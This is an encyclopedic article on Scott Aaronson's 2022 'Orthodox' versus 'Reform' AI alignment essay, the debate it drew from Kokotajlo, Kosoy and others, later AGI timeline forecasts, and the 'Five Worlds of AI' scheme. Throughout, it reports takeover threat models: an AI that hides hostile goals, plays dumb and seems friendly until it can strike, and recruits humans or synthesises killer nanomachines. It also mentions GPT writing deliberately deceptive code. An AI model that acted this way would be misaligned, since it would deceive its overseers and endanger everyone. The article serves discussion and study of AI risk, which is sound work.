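# Scott Aaronson's distinction between "Orthodox" and "Reform" AI alignment

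## The 2022 essay and its eight contrasts

In November 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote a short post, half in jest, on his blog Shtetl-Optimized about two camps among people who worry about artificial intelligence. He called them "Orthodox" and "Reform" AI alignment. The Orthodox camp holds the view of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and his institute that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals will probably kill everyone, perhaps suddenly. Aaronson placed himself in the Reform camp. Its members also take the risk seriously, but they see it as entangled with war, politics and other dangers, fear what people will do with AI at least as much as what AI will do by itself, and want to learn from existing AI systems.

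AI alignment is the problem of making very capable AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values, and also the field that studies it. In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson told a reader who wanted a definition that part of the problem is that nobody agrees on what human values are. Still, an AI that asked people what they wanted, or just left them alone, would be better aligned than one that burned them for fuel. He compared the field to aviation safety, which overlaps with aeronautical engineering but focuses mainly on crashes.

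### Aaronson and Yudkowsky

Aaronson holds a chair in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. He told The Texas Orator (2024) that he had spent twenty years on the theory of quantum computation. He specializes in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory solving a problem takes. In 2009 he and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about the limits of quantum speedups. An AI proved it in November 2026, as Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026).

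In June 2022 Aaronson took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, the company behind the text model GPT-3 and the image model DALL-E 2. *OpenAI!*, the post that announced the move, explained why he had not done so sooner. He had known of Yudkowsky's warnings since about 2005 but had kept his distance from them. Even if he granted the danger, he could not see what anyone could do about it yet. GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 changed that, because researchers could now test their intuitions on real systems.

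In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and based in Berkeley, California. For years he urged everyone who could work on AI risk to do so. By 2022 he had come close to despair. *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the breadth of human ability, would be lethal.

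The revised version, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, opens with the core of the argument. Any level of intelligence can serve almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so a highly intelligent machine is not kind by default. Whatever its goal, a capable agent does better with more resources and fewer opponents, which gives it a reason to remove humanity. Engineers also do not know how to aim such a system at the right goal. Yudkowsky writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He considers the problem deadly because the first serious failure kills everyone, so nobody learns from it. He sets a low standard for success and would accept an AGI that performed one pivotal feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing a billion people.

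### From religion to denomination

The essay begins with a common taunt, that AI alignment is an end-times religion with prophets, scriptures and a god who does not exist yet. Aaronson grants that the comparison has some truth. He had himself called Yudkowsky the "leader and prophet" of the AI-risk community that June. But he replies that technology advances whether or not anyone believes in it. Aeroplanes, for example, are real even though they resemble the dream of Icarus. One commenter, Peter Haugen, objected that belief does matter, since the Apollo programme flew only because enough people believed it was possible and funded it. That is a fair objection, but it does not answer Aaronson's main point that GPT-3 existed whether or not people believed in it.

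His other reply is the joke that gave the essay its title, that if alignment is a religion, it has grown large enough to have a Reform branch. Orthodox Jews believe that the Torah and the oral tradition come from God and are fully binding. Reform Judaism began in Germany in the early nineteenth century, and its followers believe each generation may revise the law, put ethics before ritual and seek a place within modern society. Similarly, a Reform alignment researcher honours the founder's concern without accepting every doctrine. Aaronson thought that a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and companies already belonged to this branch, though he gave no count. He left founding a Conservative branch, which in Judaism arose as a partial retreat from Reform, as "a problem for the future".

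He then listed eight differences of doctrine. The table groups them by subject and gives his numbering in brackets.

| Subject | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm (3) | An AI with strange goals that deceives people while it works to destroy them | Bad people with powerful AI, at least as much and much sooner |
| Speed (5) | An AI turns from harmless-looking to murderous within hours or days | A slow trainwreck that informed people see coming for decades |
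| Power of intelligence (8) | A superintelligence can talk or trick its way to any physical means | It would need electricity, machinery and probably human allies |
| The public (2) | Most people cannot follow the issue, so outreach achieves little | Winning broad public support is close to an absolute duty |
| Pivotal acts (6) | One drastic act may be needed to prevent misaligned AI | Such an act could bring on the calamity |
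| Existing systems (4) | Of limited interest, because their dangers are trivial by comparison | One of the few sources of feedback on safety ideas |
| What decides the outcome (1) | A few elite engineers, within a decade or two | AI together with everything else |
| Mainstream science (7) | Too slow, so its norms have to go | An ally to win over |

Aaronson states these positions without arguing for them. He admitted this in the comments, saying he had only suggested his leanings, "writing checks that will need to be cashed later". His reasons appear in his replies under the post and elsewhere, especially in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Critics soon called several of the Orthodox entries unfair.

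### What the danger is

A misaligned agent is an AI that pursues goals that conflict with what people want. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool or weapon. Yudkowsky fears that a misaligned agent would hide its intentions, because an AI that would be better off without humans has every reason to seem friendly until it is nearly certain of winning. Aaronson did not rule this out, but he guessed that an AI able to destroy the world with the help of bad people would arrive decades before one able to do so alone. If he is right, alignment in the narrow sense is not enough, because a model that faithfully obeys a terrorist is still dangerous. The urgent work would be deciding who can use the strongest models and under what safeguards. Aaronson defended OpenAI's refusal to release its models, arguing that anyone with a copy could remove the safeguards.

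Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI, and a takeoff that lasts hours to months is nicknamed "FOOM". Yudkowsky expects fast gains in capability to break many safeguards at once, and he bases his argument on human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and their behaviour still served that end for tens of thousands of years, even after they began farming. That link broke during a short burst of technological progress that included contraception. MIRI presents human evolution as the only known case in which an optimising process produced a general intelligence.

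Aaronson told Filan that if an AI jumped straight from harmless to secretly plotting, he would agree that humanity was doomed. But he expected the ability to deceive to develop gradually, like every other skill. Someone had asked GPT for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, in a way a reader of the code would miss, and it had produced code with a condition named "not five". He said this put its ability to deceive at about a preschooler's level. The example is a good illustration of a skill at an early stage, but it is weaker evidence about a system with its own motive to hide what it can do, which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind.

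Aaronson finds no comfort in a slow takeoff. He compares it to climate change, where people who understand the danger still cannot line up everyone's incentives to stop it. Action would then shift from attempting a technical rescue in secret to working politically, through treaties, laws, and agreements between firms that would otherwise race.

Yudkowsky and Aaronson disagree about how much power intelligence would give an AI. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. Aaronson had been reading versions of this scenario for fifteen years and expected "enormous bottlenecks" at the last step. He added that intelligence does not put people in charge even among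 humans, since most big companies employ many people smarter than the chief executive. He thought an AI trying to kill everyone would mostly have to use channels already known to be dangerous, such as pandemics and nuclear weapons. On that view, protecting against those older threats also protects against AI, as does guarding laboratories, power supplies and factories.

### What to do about it

Aaronson's belief in a near-absolute duty to bring the public along comes from his view of democracy. He told Filan that, historically, the alternative to settling disagreements democratically is violence, and that no society has a way of putting its most rational members in charge. He also disliked the Orthodox preference for secrecy, which lets wrong assumptions go uncorrected. If he is right, developers should show the world what their systems can do early enough for voters and governments to respond.

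Aaronson allowed an exception to the duty. He wrote that safety experts should of course act without public consent if that were truly the only way to save the world. But he would first remind himself some 500 times that he was "running on corrupted hardware", Yudkowsky's phrase for the human tendency toward self-deception. The phrase was circulating that month, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to AI safety.

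Consent matters most where someone proposes a pivotal act, a drastic one-time action, possibly taken with the help of an aligned AI, that stops anyone from building a misaligned one. Yudkowsky argues that hardware and know-how spread, so two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can too. A safe but weak AI can't stop those five, so he concludes that someone must use a strong one. His usual example is an AI that burns all GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. He doesn't recommend this, but offers it as a rough measure of the power required. MIRI adds that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work.

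Aaronson's essay gives a worldwide surveillance regime as its example of a pivotal act, and he objects that such an act might cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. He also thought the term was unhelpful because people knew too little about what a useful pivotal act would be. His own plan was more modest. Only a few companies can afford to train the best models, so he wanted to persuade them to adopt common safeguards, as search engines did with the file that lists which pages to skip. He hoped alignment methods would improve by the time training costs fell. He conceded to Filan that this was temporary, because others would have fairly strong models a few years later and could leave the safeguards out. Yudkowsky argues from this same point that a pivotal act is needed. Aaronson accepted a temporary solution because he expected the first harms to fall far short of the end of civilisation,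 leaving time for stricter rules.

The dispute over existing systems also depends on whether problems in early systems resemble those in later ones. Aaronson told Filan that science needs either experiments or a clear mathematical theory, because something outside the researcher has to show when he is wrong. Quantum computing had such a theory for decades before it had interesting machines, while deep learning had plenty of data and almost no theory. Alignment had neither, and the work he saw at MIRI seemed to him "almost a form of theology", a phrase he did not mean as an insult. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk from the same month as the essay, he warned that without external feedback a field risks working on whatever its influential leaders call important.

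By late 2022, Aaronson could point to some results: a little extra training had gone a surprisingly long way towards making GPT behave, and researchers had found signs inside language models of what a model "believes", even when it had learned to answer falsely. He argued to Filan that if there is a continuous path from today's models to a dangerous AI, there should also be one from today's safeguards to those needed for that AI. The practical advice is to work on current models.

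MIRI disputes the inference. Yudkowsky argues that some problems first appear when a system is strong enough to have a real option of defeating its makers, and that a patch that worked on a toy version would fail at that point. Gradual growth in ability alone does not settle the dispute, since a system that improves gradually can still gain that option suddenly.

### AI's place in the world

Aaronson describes the Orthodox as believing that climate change or a war over Taiwan matters only through its effect on a handful of engineers. He replied that AI and the world's other problems all affect one another. An invasion of Taiwan could change which power gets chips from TSMC, the island's dominant chipmaker. American limits on chip sales to China, imposed partly out of worry about AI, might make China more aggressive towards Taiwan. He told Filan that AI was one ingredient in a "stew of worries".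 He was generally suspicious of forecasting the future of civilisation from a single invention while knowing almost nothing else about the world, and knew of no case in which anyone had done so. If he is right, nobody has to drop everything for alignment, and a diplomat who keeps the peace in the Taiwan Strait is also contributing to AI safety.

Of the eight contrasts, Aaronson defended his position on mainstream science most fully. Yudkowsky complained that safety researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish, and that the field could not recognise real progress. MIRI warned that a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. Aaronson wanted research that computer scientists outside the field could recognise as correct and original. A commenter named Simon accused him of following status by joining the cause only once it was respectable. Aaronson called this "not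 entirely false" and answered with a comparison.

Aaronson wrote that science is almost literally a blockchain, the kind of shared ledger that underlies Bitcoin, because each paper cites earlier ones just as each new block refers back to earlier blocks. In his account, anyone may add a block, and a good enough block can redirect the whole chain or undo decades of it, but nobody can break off into a private fork and keep the authority the main chain has earned. Sometimes an iconoclast declares that the chain ought to be somewhere far away. If many people's work moves it part of the way there over the next twenty years, the iconoclast laughs at them as careerists who waited until it was safe. The researchers feel like engineers who have landed a craft on Mars and must now give the credit to a science-fiction author.

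Aaronson thought a field needs both prophets and people whose results convince others. The physicist David Deutsch was a prophet of quantum computing, but the field also needed Peter Shor, whose results convinced the world that quantum speedups were real. So Aaronson was happy to give Yudkowsky the respect "that a Reform Jew pays to Moses".

The advice for researchers is to publish work the mainstream can check, and to join a fringe subject once they can see a path into the mainstream. Aaronson had already admitted that he did this himself and that the principle might be self-serving. The comparison explains well why the chain deserves trust, but it explains less about speed. Taking twenty years is tolerable if takeoff is slow and people survive the mistakes, so this contrast depends heavily on the one about FOOM.

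In the comments under the post, Aaronson proposed a ninth difference, which concerns temperament more than doctrine. Reform people feel a constant urge to explain the basics to those who find them ridiculous, in search of common ground. The Orthodox are sure enough of the basics not to care who laughs, so they are free to debate "the finer points of the law". Aaronson showed the Reform tendency himself, spending much of the thread arguing patiently with sceptics. One was the physicist Mark Srednicki, who thought the threat from AGI was essentially nil. Aaronson told him that he was tired of total confidence about AI's future in either direction. He said this was the deepest reason he was Reform, because it seemed the most comfortable place for someone who admits to not knowing.

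## Objections to the distinction and what became of the labels

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked at OpenAI and later became a well-known forecaster of AI progress, wrote the most detailed reply to the list. He commented under Aaronson's post, responding to the eight contrasts one by one from the Orthodox side. He accepted the first four as "a bit lopsided/biased but basically right" and called the other four unfair mischaracterisations.

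### The exchange with Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo mostly used the first four contrasts to argue that the Orthodox are right. Climate change, pandemics and nuclear war are serious risks, he wrote, but much smaller than the risk from an unaligned AGI, and the outcome depends on how a thousand or so engineers train and deploy their systems. He agreed that people armed with AI could destroy the world before AI could do so alone, but he expected the gap to last about a year, while Aaronson expected decades. He put the chance that people would destroy the world in that year at about 5%.

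He also agreed that it is hard to get feedback from reality about a deceptive AGI. He saw this as a reason for pessimism, because people have a terrible record of solving problems without such feedback. Aaronson answered that recent years had taught researchers a good deal, for instance that art and intellectual work are much easier to automate than robust interaction with the physical world. Kokotajlo thought "potentially relevant" was a low bar for Aaronson's examples, and only the work on reading a model's beliefs from its inner layers excited him. He expected that the methods used to make current models behave would fail on systems smarter than people.

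Kokotajlo's corrections to the last four contrasts concern what the Orthodox believe. He wrote that even Yudkowsky often spoke of a takeoff of something like six months. Kokotajlo's own range was a few months to a few years. He said the Orthodox also worry that a pivotal act could cause the calamity it was meant to prevent, but they expect that without one somebody will build a misaligned AI anyway. Aaronson's example of a pivotal act was worldwide surveillance, which seemed to Kokotajlo close to what governments already do when they look for secret nuclear and biological weapons projects and pressure whoever runs them. He still wanted to drop the term "pivotal act", because it lets people justify building more capable AI by saying they will use it for good.

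Kokotajlo also said that the Orthodox would love mainstream science to join them and doubt only that it can change quickly enough. He rejected the charge of "repudiating its norms" if it meant lowering the standard of evidence, but accepted it as a difference over strategy if it meant sending research straight to AI companies without waiting for a prestigious journal. He agreed that an AI needs electricity and some way to act on the world, but he expected a smart one to get both fairly easily by playing dumb, seeming nice, and then using persuasion or hacking. He suspected that the main question was how hard it would be for the AI to recruit human allies.

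Aaronson called these amendments "quibbles" that left the basic lines of disagreement in place. That is fair for most of them, but less so for pivotal acts. His list attributed the fear that such acts would backfire to the Reform side, but if both camps share it, they disagree about whether doing nothing is even more dangerous. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, challenged a contrast that Kokotajlo had accepted, pointing out that Yudkowsky had praised some research on existing systems and that MIRI had its own project on training language models.

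### Timelines and takeoff

Aaronson and Kokotajlo made more progress once they put numbers on their views. Aaronson proposed calling a takeoff of a year or less "FOOM", a takeoff of a decade or more "not-FOOM", and anything in between indeterminate. He placed himself firmly in the "not-FOOM" group. Kokotajlo was fairly confident that takeoff would take less than a decade and thought it could easily take less than a year.

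Aaronson had also written that for at least the next century, AI would be severely limited by its interfaces with the physical world. Kokotajlo took this to mean that Aaronson expected superhuman AI in a hundred years or more. If that were correct, Kokotajlo said, the Reform position would be right "pretty much across the board". He said he would be Reform himself if he expected superhuman AI to take many decades, or if he were confident that takeoff would last more than ten years. He asked Aaronson when he expected superhuman AI, but did not get a date. Another commenter, Zack Davis, asked how well people in 1922 would have predicted the limits of machinery in 2022.

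Other readers also traced the whole dispute to takeoff. One, writing as ultimaniacy, argued that AI differs in kind from other technologies only if Yudkowsky is right about FOOM and about the first failure being fatal. Otherwise, in this reader's view, AI is one of many risks that are hard to predict.

Kosoy gave a good reason to doubt that so much depends on speed. In her slow-takeoff scenario, people gradually put AI in charge of everything because it does the work better and cheaper. Accidents happen, but they are easy to fix, since an AI that cannot yet overpower people has every incentive to cooperate. Humanity eventually faces "an AI civilization" that already controls the machinery people need to survive, so the scenario ends the way the Orthodox camp fears, even without FOOM.

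Since then, forecast dates have moved closer to those of Kokotajlo, who now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

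A larger revision followed in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of reaching that pace by November at under 4%.

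All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happen, a large part of the takeoff will fit into about a year, roughly Aaronson's threshold for FOOM.

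Alarm about the near future no longer marks a person as Orthodox. In 2022 Aaronson placed the view of mainstream science held by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, somewhere between the two camps. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Christiano thought AI could take over within six to twelve months and had called for a pause. Mowshowitz himself put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if there weren't something close to one by the end of 2028.

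The more basic objection concerns the step from automated AI research to superintelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, pointed out that METR measured only automated AI research. People who expect a long wait usually think obstacles outside AI research, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, will delay superintelligence.

In *AI Takeoff*, the forum writer ronbodkin (2026) estimated the effect of a bottleneck of this kind. He adapted the AI Futures model so that AI is slow to learn one part of research judgement, which is telling whether a gain on a test is also a gain in real use. His version predicts AI that beats top experts in February 2029. When he lets that skill grow as fast as the AI Futures model assumes, the date moves twenty months earlier, to June 2027. Nobody has measured well how fast the skill grows.

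Past forecasting errors favour the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected less than happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. None of the forecasters discussed here defends a wait of many decades, which was Kokotajlo's condition for joining the Reform side. The length of the takeoff is less settled, and the debate about it still resembles Aaronson's earlier argument about bottlenecks.

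### How far intelligence goes

Aaronson's eighth contrast included the claim that "here just like in high school" there are limits to what pure intelligence can achieve. Kosoy thought the comparison confused intelligence with being a nerd. She wrote that charisma is also a product of the mind, and that a single AI could combine the talents of a brilliant scientist, a charismatic politician, a shrewd businessman and a military strategist.

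Aaronson told another commenter, John Lawrence Aspden, to forget about high school and explain why winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics don't rule the world. If the answer was that the rich and powerful are more intelligent in some broader sense, Aaronson argued, people might as well drop the word "intelligence" and talk directly about the "ability to attain wealth and power". Kosoy more or less accepted this. She replied that in discussions of AI risk, "intelligence" had always meant the ability to reach one's goals, whatever they are, in an uncertain world.

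Her definition of intelligence as the ability to reach goals answers the charge of confusion, but it also makes a superintelligence good at reaching goals by definition. That leaves open whether training a machine to write code and prove theorems also gives it the skills of a politician. Aspden thought that speed alone would help a great deal. He asked Aaronson to imagine doing a year's work every thirty seconds, or having a week to think between every sentence he spoke.

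When he wrapped up the thread, Aaronson explained why he had brought up nerds. He believed that much of the Orthodox position's persuasiveness came from disbelief that a superhuman AI would take orders from people far less intelligent. But clever employees, he argued, obey less clever bosses all the time. In his account, those who rise to the top seem to have a way of convincing a large enough faction that they share its values, and intelligence sometimes helps with that and sometimes gets in the way.

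Kosoy denied that this was the central intuition. She wrote that Aaronson was describing "primate status politics", and that an AI would not care about status. In the standard thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns people into paperclips because its search for plans that produce many paperclips led it to do so, not because it resents taking orders. Kosoy was right about the motive, and the obedience of clever employees is little reassurance if an AI's goals conflict with those of its makers. But Aaronson's examples are also some evidence on a separate question, how much power extra cleverness gives.

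### Barak and Edelman

Two other computer scientists, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, had independently reached a similar view. Barak, a friend of Aaronson's, wrote to tell him that they had just released a long essay, *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. In it, they placed themselves in Aaronson's Reform "religion" and supplied much of the argument that his list had left out.

They accept that AI will far surpass people in many fields, and ask what else must be true before people lose control. First, there must be a powerful AI with long-term goals, meaning goals on the scale of taking over the world, which require planning across years and among many other agents. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing a program to a specification are short-term goals, because others can judge the product on its own merits.

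They doubt the second condition, which is that only AIs with long-term goals would be powerful in several key fields. They consider this condition necessary because a rogue AI would face humans with excellent short-term AI of their own.

Their main reason for doubt is that the world is chaotic. An elaborate weather model beats a simple one over a few days, but its advantage fades as the forecast reaches further ahead, and they expect the same of strategy. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be much better than a human one, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage. As evidence, they cite the Swedish army's entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. Aaronson noticed that he had made the same point about bosses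 and their staff. The comparison covers only the range of human ability, so it is weak evidence about a mind far outside that range.

Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term goals are hard to train. Suppose a system gets its reward only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is then (1 − *p*)^*H*, which shrinks exponentially as *H* grows. With a 1% risk at each step, the chance is about 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000.

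For this reason they expected developers to keep training on short tasks, as with GPT-3, which learned to predict one word fragment at a time. They argued that such a system does not start scheming for later rewards. For example, after ten repetitions of "blah" the next "blah" is very easy to predict, so a model that wanted a high total score could fill the page with them, but GPT-3 does not do this. They conceded in a footnote that training on short episodes might still produce long-term goals by accident, but thought that avoiding this would be easier than aligning an AI built to have such goals.

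A reader of Barak and Edelman's blog objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that beats humanity, so they would have to rule out every such strategy. Their passage on training is also out of date. They wrote that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Four years later, Todd listed it, along with AI agents, among the four drivers of progress that had kept working. Barak and Edelman's claim about chaos is harder to test. A superhuman AI researcher would not refute it, because research is the sort of work they expected AI to excel at.

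### The quarrel over the names

Some readers objected more to the division into two columns than to the list's contents. A commenter called "I" wrote that the contrasts split the real clusters of opinion; for instance, many people who do not expect doom are still wary of public campaigns. Another, Ilio, went through the list in a comment on Aaronson's post and sided with Reform on five points, Orthodox on two and neither on one. Kokotajlo also took the Reform side on acting without public consent, and said that Yudkowsky did as well.

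Connor Flexman leaned Reform on many of the points but still disliked the post. He wrote that it set two groups against each other and made one sound overconfident and elitist. He called the Orthodox entries "moral strawmen". He argued that it might be true that public opinion can do little to help align an AI, but that after such a description nobody could say so without inviting moral criticism. He would have considered it "a serious potshot" if an Orthodox writer had published the same kind of list about the Reform side.

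On the forum Yudkowsky founded, one reader went further and accused Aaronson of ideological warfare, saying he had invented two tribes, joined one in the same post, and given it a name that implies the other is defective. A subtler worry was that people's views would shift towards whichever of the two descriptions was closer, when the field was young and still needed to explore.

The case for the labels is that many outsiders knew of only one camp. A member of the effective altruism movement, which had brought many people into AI safety, suggested that a Reform option would let newcomers take the subject seriously without committing to something that sounded radical. A sceptic in the thread, who signed as "J", had assumed that most researchers in the field were Orthodox and was relieved to learn otherwise. The labels give such readers a more accurate picture of the field, even if two camps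 are still too few.

This benefit depends on the two camps having something in common, which some commenters doubted. One of them, "R", thought Aaronson had relabeled opponents of the AI-risk movement as a branch of it. That overstates the matter, because Aaronson put the chance of human extinction within a century at one in six or more and expected AI to play some part if it came. He also said he argued with both sides, insisting to admirers of the psychologist Steven Pinker that superhuman AI was possible at all and to admirers of Yudkowsky that it would not automatically go FOOM.

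The labels did not spread widely. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell repeated them in a December 2022 Quanta Magazine article on what it means to align AI with human values, and Aaronson kept using them for a while. There is little sign that anyone else adopted them between 2024 and 2026. By then people had a plainer way to group one another, by their timelines, as when Tadepalli writes of those "who have long timelines".

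### The Orthodox turn to the public

The second contrast, on public outreach, has held up least well over time. In 2022 Kokotajlo still defended the Orthodox side of it. He wrote that most people accept vaccines without understanding how they work because they defer to experts, so the important thing is to convince the experts. He believed the public would be "FURIOUS" if it understood what the AI industry was doing, but that it would find out too late. He also asked whether Aaronson had sought public approval for his project at OpenAI, or whether OpenAI had sought it for the release of GPT-3. He added that Reform people should not claim to speak for public opinion until somebody had run polls.

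A few months later, in March 2023, Yudkowsky took his case to the public in Time magazine, calling for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs. In 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of the technical research it was known for. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), a MIRI introduction that Yudkowsky co-wrote, says that the pace of AI had caught governments and voters "flat-footed" and aims to bring readers up to speed. It argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can still avert catastrophe. It appeared on Yudkowsky's old forum a month before the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out.

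MIRI now does much of what Aaronson asked of the Reform side, though for a different reason. He regards winning people over as close to a duty in itself, while MIRI needs public support because only governments can enforce a halt. The difference would matter if well-informed voters decided to go ahead with superintelligence anyway.

The change also affects the contrast about pivotal acts. Kokotajlo had suggested replacing that term with a plain statement that the world must coordinate not to build unaligned AI above a certain level of capability. Lifland and colleagues now ask for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. The agreement would serve the purpose of a pivotal act, but governments would have to negotiate it openly.

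## Five possible futures and the safety research done at OpenAI

In May 2023 Aaronson gave a talk called "Reform AI Alignment" at a gathering in Montenegro. He repeated his view that a science needs either data or a clear mathematical theory, and drew a rule from it: "Whatever the worry, start where you can make progress!" He meant the rule both for people in AI ethics, who mostly fear bias and the abuse of AI by powerful companies, and for people in alignment, who fear extinction. He named seven areas that he thought were ready for progress. They included tests for dangerous abilities, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and the text watermarks he was developing at OpenAI. He added that researchers might as well work on these areas even if Yudkowsky were right, and asked what the better agenda was.

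Mikhail Samin proposed a different agenda in a comment on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. He argued that the danger comes from superhuman agents and that people will get only one chance to experiment with them, so the field needs a rigorous theory that describes such agents and identifies which ones are aligned with people. He knew of only one serious attempt, infra-Bayesianism, which tries to model how an agent can form beliefs and make decisions in a world too complicated for it to represent exactly. He expected that some attempts would succeed if there were a hundred of them and thousands of people working on them. Samin retracted the comment after Aaronson replied by email, but it remains the natural objection from the Orthodox side.

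Aaronson addressed this point in his April 2023 interview with Filan, comparing AI safety to an old shower that runs freezing cold. Someone who turns the tap and feels no change will keep turning, and may get scalded. It is safer to turn it until the water warms a little, then slow down and learn from each further turn. He conceded that nobody could rule out a sudden jump to deadly AI, but said that preventing one would have meant halting technology without a reason that others could check, and he doubted that the world would have agreed. This argument is about feasibility and gives no assurance that lessons from weak systems will carry over to strong ones. A theory of the kind Samin wanted might also provide a reason to halt that others could check.

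### Five worlds

Ten days before the talk, Aaronson had published *Five Worlds of AI*, a joint post with Barak, who had argued in an essay with Edelman that AI would not take over. Aaronson and Barak sorted the possible futures with three questions. The first is whether AI progress stalls, and if it does, the result is "AI-Fizzle". If it doesn't, the other two questions are whether civilisation continues in a form that people today would recognise and whether the result is good or bad, which gives four more worlds.

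| | Good for people | Bad for people |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation recognisably continues | Futurama | AI-Dystopia |
| Civilisation does not recognisably continue | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |

In AI-Fizzle, the cost of better AI rises so steeply that people remain cheaper and more reliable in most jobs, and AI disappoints as nuclear power did. In Futurama, AI changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, but it remains a tool. It proves hard theorems and does much of the work of experts, and people get used to this. Most of the harm comes from human negligence or malice. AI-Dystopia makes the same technical assumptions, but AI is used for surveillance, destroys jobs, enriches a small elite, and removes an old protection against tyranny, which is that the people who carry out orders can refuse them.

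Singularia and Paperclipalypse both require AI that improves itself without human data or human-supplied hardware and pursues its own goals in the physical world. In Singularia the AI treats people as a kindly god would, while in Paperclipalypse it is hostile or indifferent to them, and they die out. In the standard version of Paperclipalypse, the AI pretends to be a docile tool until it can strike, so no smaller disaster comes first as a warning. Orthodox researchers fear this outcome, whereas the Reform concern with misuse is mostly about whether the future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

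Aaronson and Barak modeled their five worlds on a 1995 paper by the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo. The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, depending on the answers to this and related questions. In "Algorithmica" such problems are all easy, and in "Heuristica" hard cases exist but rarely turn up. "Pessiland" has plenty of hard problems, but none that can be used for cryptography. "Minicrypt" allows cryptography between people who already share a key, and "Cryptomania" allows it between strangers. Only one of these worlds can be real, and which one is a mathematical fact that nobody yet knows. Aaronson and Barak acknowledged that their own worlds, by contrast, can mix, that society can pass from one to another, and that one person might call a future Futurama while another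 calls the same future AI-Dystopia.

A LessWrong reader thought this difference undermined the scheme. The post sorts worlds by how they end and describes one typical example of each, which makes the five look far apart. But two nearly identical worlds, differing in one person's decision, could end in different categories. The reader concluded that the categories can't guide action. That is mostly right about research but less so about law, where Aaronson and Barak did draw practical conclusions. In Futurama, they wrote, regulation should mainly spread access to AI and stop a few firms or governments from hoarding power, with trials before release as for medicines. In Paperclipalypse, ordinary regulation could at best delay the end by a few years, and perhaps only a worldwide ban backed by military force would help. They suggested that people might therefore concentrate on the other worlds,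 however likely this one was. The suggestion assumes that a ban is out of reach, which Yudkowsky, who was already campaigning for one, would have disputed.

Yudkowsky replied under the post on a different point, denying that his scenario needs an AI with one strange obsession, such as paperclips. He said an AI might have thousands of small desires, nine-tenths of them easy to satisfy, but that satisfying the rest would use up all the nearby galaxies. He thought very few possible sets of desires are best satisfied by a world in which people live happily, so an AI would be unlikely to acquire one by accident. Barak answered that a thousand desires strong enough to consume galaxies amount to the same thing as one. He wrote that most humans recoil from any goal that would consume even the Earth, and have come to value preserving other species. He also expected the future to remain hard to predict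 for any intelligence, which would give an AI a reason to keep people around in case they proved useful. This offers limited comfort, since an AI could keep a few people around without leaving them in charge.

The forecasting site Metaculus turned the five worlds into a question that closes at the end of 2049. In October 2025, the 245 forecasters on *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) gave Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%. That left about a quarter for Paperclipalypse and AI-Fizzle, which had been at 16.5% and 11.8% in July 2025. These figures predate the shorter timelines of November 2026. They may also understate Paperclipalypse, because no one would survive to credit a forecaster for predicting it.

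### How the watermark works

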